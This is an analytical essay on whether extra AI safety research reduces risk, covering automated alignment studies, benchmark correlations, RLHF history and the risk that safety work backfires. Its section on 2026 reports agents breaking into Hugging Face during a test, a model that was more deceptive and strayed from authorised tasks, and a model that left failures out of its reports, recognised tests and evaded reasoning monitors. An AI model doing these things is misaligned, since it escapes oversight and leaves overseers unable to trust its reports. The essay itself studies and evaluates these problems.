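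For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the ability to make that many attempts is a real advantage of automation, especially when an agent costs about $4 an hour to run and the researchers were paid $150.

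A smaller experiment came closer to Leike's plan, in which each model helps align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

The second study tested whether models can tell which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten safety researchers score proposals written by an AI model, discuss their disagreements with a partner and revise their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher confidently preferred one proposal to the other. Other researchers would agree with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better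 than the 50% expected from guessing.

Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest, which suggests that models may get better at this. But with only 92 pairs, differences of a few points between models could easily be luck.

The 77% figure overstates how well the people did. Before the discussions and the filtering, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Some had misread a proposal, but many disagreements came from different expectations about which techniques would work, or different views of what made a proposal important or tractable. Experts who disagree this much about single projects are unlikely to agree on the tractability of the whole field. The low agreement also makes it hard to train a model to do better, because there are no reliable answers to train it on.

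### Why the two results point in different directions

In Chen's study, every attempt received a score within hours, so an agent with mediocre judgement could succeed by trying many things and keeping what worked. Choosing between research proposals offers no such feedback. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger benchmark, found a similar weakness in choosing research. AI agents read a field's papers up to the end of 2025 and proposed what to do next. Across more than 90,000 proposals, their ideas fell well short of the research that people in those fields went on to publish. The agents were better at finding promising directions than at turning them into concrete approaches.

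Leike replies that choosing what to work on takes up only a small part of his team's time, and that a company could make up for poor judgement by having models try many ideas, keep the interesting results and repeat those experiments several times. This should catch errors that show up when an experiment is repeated, but it will not catch a mistaken assumption that every copy of the model shares.

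*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that this could lead a company to release a dangerous system in good faith, even if the AIs doing the research aren't sabotaging anything. Somebody has to combine many imperfect studies into one judgement about whether the next model is safe, and that judgement depends on how likely the studies are to be wrong together.

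Suppose a company runs ten tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if the tests fail independently, but still 10% if they all fail for the same reason. Someone who wrongly assumes the tests are independent will be far too confident, even if they have each test's error rate right.

Copies of one AI model have the same training and the same weaknesses. Human scientists share blind spots too, as when physicists spent much of the nineteenth century believing in an invisible medium that carried light, but different groups of people tend to make different mistakes and to criticise one another. Training on human approval adds to the problem, because the errors that survive will tend to be those reviewers do not notice. Using models from several companies would help, though those models also learn from much of the same text.

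Bowkis and colleagues point out that most sciences correct their errors over time because a false belief eventually leads to a failed experiment. If the false belief is that a powerful AI is safe, the failed experiment could itself be a catastrophe. This is a strong objection to letting AI systems judge whether their successors are safe, but a much weaker one to having them work on faults that people can measure, which could still remove a good deal of risk.

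### Evidence from later in 2026

The improvement of 2025 did not continue smoothly. In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity abilities, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Developers find faults by testing, but testing capable agents can itself do harm.

In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A newer model can evidently be worse aligned than its predecessor. The decision also shows that tests can reduce risk without improving any model, if the company acts on bad results.

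OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the company's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. An automated researcher that did this might report a result without mentioning that part of the experiment had failed.

It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Leike's evidence that test awareness mattered little came from Anthropic's models, and he said he could not speak for other companies'. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that alignment is falling behind. That may be too pessimistic about this one model, but a good score is weaker evidence when the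 model recognises tests.

### What the tests leave open about extra effort

All these tests measure how models behave, not how much an extra researcher or dollar would change the risk. Anthropic's models improved between May and November 2025, but Leike does not say how many people worked on the improvements or how much worse the models would have been with half as many. Companies would have done some of the work anyway. The scores don't measure risk either, and some safety benchmarks mostly track how capable a model is.

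One researcher did most of the work that almost eliminated agentic misalignment, while a team that spent much of the same year on tasks that are hard to judge made almost no progress. Extra effort seems to help a lot with faults that people can see and measure, but much less with the problems that Leike and Hubinger consider hardest. If most of the remaining risk comes from those problems, the progress of 2025 makes AI risk look more tractable than it is.

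Chen's study includes one real comparison between more and less human input. The researchers gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no difference. But the agents in both groups had read earlier papers, so this result does not mean that human research was useless. Without that reading, in a single run on sycophancy, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement instead of 29%.

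For someone deciding whether to join the field, this suggests that proposing another fix for a well-known fault is becoming less useful. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that automation could free people to decide what is worth measuring, work out how future systems might fail and design new tests. The *TASTE* results support this division of labour for now.

Automation also makes it harder to say what doubling the effort means. Around the time of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's alignment managers said in an informal poll that they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Effort can therefore grow a good deal without new hires, and counting researchers won't measure that growth.

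Researchers could measure the effect of extra effort more directly. They already plant hidden faults in models to study them. They could give such models to teams of different sizes, with the same time and tools, and see how many more faults the larger teams find and fix. This would show how much doubling a team helps, but only for faults that people know how to plant.

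## Whether safety work can increase the risk

Extra safety work can increase AI risk, though the estimates so far assume that it either helps or does nothing. In the best-known example, people who were worried about AI helped start three of the companies now racing to build it.

### How worried people came to build AI

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were concerned about AI safety before they co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, their first funder. Some of the people who founded OpenAI in 2015 feared what would happen if Google, which by then owned DeepMind, controlled the technology. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose.

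The founders of these companies took the danger seriously and decided to build AI themselves. None of the companies came from a safety technique that went wrong. This history therefore counts more against raising the alarm and recruiting talented people than against technical research, but doubling the field's effort would mean more of all three.

How much harm it did depends on who would have built AI otherwise. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving and works at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an October 2025 interview, he guesses that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, because rivals who don't believe in the risk would take the money and much of the talent. Karnofsky is not a neutral judge, since his wife co-founded Anthropic and he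 has a large financial stake in it. His guess is also about 2025, when there were plenty of rivals. There were very few in 2010, so an introduction to an investor could have mattered much more then.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a clearer case of safety research with commercial effects. People rate or compare a model's answers. A second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge what it does.

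Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also makes a better product. A model trained only on internet text continues whatever text it is given, while one also trained on human ratings is more likely to answer the question and less likely to produce text that would embarrass its maker. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022.

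Christiano defended RLHF research in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution, and that more ambitious methods, such as having AIs debate each other, use the same components. He also thought companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, and that imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during his years there, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days.

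One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano credited the chat interface and easy access instead. The discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* shows that their views were closer than they first seemed. The critic put all AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed it would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks at most. The critic thought this money would speed things up three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, which would raise Christiano's upper estimate to ten weeks at most.

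Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, was hostile to some users. One critic took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product, but it was only a rough test, and it relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

Another objection was that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had no benefit either. He replied that doing something sooner matters, which is true of the harm as well as the benefit.

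Critics also worried that RLHF hides problems, because it teaches a model to avoid what looks bad to people rather than what is bad. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that they need to study the realistic examples it provides of models misleading their supervisors.

A delay of days or weeks seems worth accepting for a method that so much later alignment research has used. The estimates leave out the possibility that ChatGPT made the race between companies much more reckless, an outcome the critic thought unlikely but very harmful. They also leave out the public alarm that followed, which gave MIRI its "glimmer of hope" about governments.

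### Safety benchmarks that measure capabilities

Safety work can also backfire by making people think AI is getting safer when it is only getting more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often safety benchmarks allow this mistake. They gave each of several dozen language models a capabilities score, based on the main pattern in results across 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in chat models' results on those tests. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on capabilities also ranked higher on each safety benchmark.

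In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models look safer, and a negative one means that they look less safe.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in scalable oversight research) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
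| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capabilities, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model. For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

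The choice of measure can matter more than the topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in chat models, because the score also improves when a model is right more often. A measure of calibration error alone had a 20% correlation with accuracy.

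A high correlation suggests that the property a benchmark measures will probably improve anyway, so researchers may do more good elsewhere. It doesn't show that the property is unimportant, or that research on the benchmark makes models more capable. A benchmark with a low correlation may still be a bad one. Ren and colleagues' conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research goes beyond their evidence, which leaves out areas without established benchmarks, such as detecting hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

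*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same capability ranked models similarly, while those meant to measure the same safety property often did not, possibly because a property like bias has several aspects. However, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. Safety work can therefore achieve things that capabilities work does not, but doubling everything that people call safety research would partly mean doubling capabilities research.

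### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) that even research that solves a safety problem could make a catastrophe more likely. Company leaders and governments will hold back a system until the safety problems they understand look solved, but will release it despite problems they overlook or don't understand. Solving the first kind sooner therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the second.

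Suppose the visible problems will take six years to solve and the hidden ones five. Leaders release the system in year six, when both are solved. If twice as many researchers work on the visible problems and solve them in three years, leaders release the system in year three, two years before the hidden ones are solved.

Dai concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. Examples in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* include people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the danger that AI systems bad at philosophy will lead us into permanent mistakes.

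The argument fails if leaders don't hold systems back. One reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If companies will release a system regardless of its visible faults, fixing those faults only makes it safer. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows that leaders do sometimes wait, though OpenAI released a successor only two months later.

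The same reader suspected that researchers neglect many of the hidden problems for good reason. If the problems that leaders can see are also the most important, following Dai's advice would take researchers away from urgent work. Dai also considers a reply, based on Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers may have to solve the visible problems first to learn how to solve the hidden ones. This is plausible for aligning more capable models, but less so for questions about power or philosophy.

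### When only cautious companies use the research

Good research can also backfire when only some companies adopt its results. Suppose researchers keep discovering useful safeguards that no law requires. Cautious companies adopt them, spend time and computing power on extra tests, and retrain models that fail. Reckless companies don't, so they pull ahead. Their better models attract investors and help to build the next generation, which widens the gap. The first really dangerous system is then more likely to come from a reckless company than if the research had never existed.

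The weak step in this argument is the assumption that safeguards slow companies down a lot. The leading companies have had similar capabilities despite very different attitudes to safety. Karnofsky thinks a company at the frontier can develop safeguards so cheap that its rivals will copy them. Some safeguards will still be expensive, and the obvious remedy is to make those compulsory. Uneven adoption is therefore a stronger reason to spend more on policy alongside research than to do less research.

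### Whether anyone can weigh the effects

Safety work can help and harm in so many ways that some philosophers doubt anyone can tell whether the good will outweigh the harm, a problem they call cluelessness. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple cases from complex ones.

Helping someone across the road is a simple case. It delays a few strangers by seconds, which may change which children they conceive, and those children's lives will have far larger effects than the help did. You have no reason to think these effects will be better if you help than if you walk past, so you can treat better and worse as equally likely and ignore them, even though they won't actually cancel out.

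AI safety work is a complex case, in which there are particular reasons to expect good effects and others to expect bad ones, and we can't assume that they balance. For example, RLHF may have taught researchers how to align later models, but it may also have intensified an AI race.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about this problem, said in *Quotes* (December 2025) that nobody can weigh such effects precisely enough to call work on AI risk good or bad in expectation "without making an arbitrary call". DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three steps:

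- To prefer one action for the good of everyone, you need a reason to expect its total consequences to be better. A rule of thumb is not enough by itself.
- If you understand the consequences only roughly, you can estimate their value only as a range. When one action looks better on some reasonable estimates and worse on others, you can't rank them.
- We understand the long-run consequences of our actions very roughly indeed. People keep finding considerations that turn an apparently good action into a bad one, and there are probably more to find.

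Some critics reply that the consequences we haven't thought of should cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether those consequences are good or bad overall doesn't mean they cancel out. Others say our intuitions are at least slightly better than chance, which would be enough to guide decisions. DiGiovanni thinks we have no direct evidence of that for questions about the whole future.

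The researcher Richard Ngo objects that ordinary decisions also involve unknown consequences and crude models, yet we aren't clueless about them. This is a good reason not to treat every gap in our knowledge as proof that we are clueless. DiGiovanni replies that in ordinary life we understand the mechanisms better and have a record of success. His reply applies less to preventing an AI takeover in the next 20 years, which is much closer to an ordinary decision than improving the next billion years is.

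The cluelessness argument also applies to other causes. Bed nets save children from malaria, but nobody knows their effect on all future generations either. Cluelessness is therefore a reason to avoid AI safety work in particular only if we care more about effects we can foresee.

### Karnofsky's odds

In his interview, Karnofsky is very optimistic about what people can do but very unsure whether it will help. He lists 39 projects that he is excited about, including training deceptive models to study how to detect them, blocking jailbreaks, stopping anyone from planting secret loyalties in a model, and training AIs to do alignment research. Safety work used to involve a lot of theorising with little feedback, but he says much of it now has clear goals, and people can tell whether they have met them.

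When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether the odds of such a project doing good rather than harm were more like 60/40 or 51/49, Karnofsky said "worse than 51/49". An alignment method might draw people away from a better one, or convince them that the problem is solved. It might help a small group control powerful AI and use it to seize power. A safety researcher could also do harm by annoying the wrong person. Policy is just as difficult, because concentrating AI in fewer hands makes it easier to regulate but also easier to abuse.

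Wiblin thought 60/40 odds were reasonable for effects over the next 20 to 50 years, though most projects would probably make no difference. Karnofsky broadly agreed that the odds improve when the aim is smaller. He still thinks AI is probably the most important cause, but because of this doubt he doesn't think it beats other causes by several orders of magnitude.

A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety research, similarly doubts that any action aimed at the long-term future can have a high chance of helping, and suggests 60% or 70% as the limit. They hope that many slightly favourable bets will add up to a good result.

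Karnofsky makes the same point about doubling all safety work, which he thinks would have better odds than 51/49. A hundred independent bets of equal size at 51/49 come out ahead only about 54% of the time, but 10,000 do about 98% of the time. Real projects are less independent, and if they all rest on the same mistaken idea, they will fail together. One disaster could also outweigh many successes.

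### What backfire does to the score

More bets make an overall gain more likely, but they don't raise the average gain from each bet. If each bet has a 51% chance of a gain and a 49% chance of an equal loss, the average gain per bet is only 2% of the gain from a successful one. Two points on the solvability scale represent a factor of ten, so the deduction from the solvability score is easy to calculate.

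| Odds of helping or harming | Share of the gross effect that remains | Change in solvability score |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 20% | −1.4 |
| 55/45 | 10% | −2 |
| 51/49 | 2% | −3.4 |
| 50/50 | 0% | No score possible |
| 45/55 | −10% | No score possible |

The deduction applies only to scores that ignore the chance that safety work backfires. The undecided person in the earlier example expected the next doubling to avert four percentage points of risk, assuming extra work never does harm. If the work instead had a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, the doubling would avert 0.4 points on average. At 51/49, it would avert only 0.08.

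A small edge can still matter a lot when the stakes are high. If the catastrophe is extinction, reducing its probability by 0.08 percentage points saves more than six million lives in expectation. But the edge has to be real, and odds of 51/49 leave little margin for error. If the average loss is just 5% larger than the average gain, the work does more harm than good. If the average loss is half the average gain, about a quarter of the gross effect remains and the deduction is only 1.2 points. The size of the possible harms therefore matters at least as much as the odds, but people who quote odds rarely estimate it.

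Doing nothing is no safer, because leaving AI to people who don't worry about its risks also has unpredictable consequences. This answers the objection that uncertainty is a reason to avoid safety work, without showing that the work is worth doing.

Someone who can only narrow the chance of helping to between 45% and 60% can't say whether the work is good or bad, because the net effect could be anywhere from −10% to +20% of the gross effect. They could take the midpoint, 52.5%, and deduct 2.6 points, but DiGiovanni would call that choice arbitrary. A logarithmic scale can't show this uncertainty because it has no score for making the problem worse. Even its lowest score, 0, means that doubling the effort solves 0.01% of the problem.
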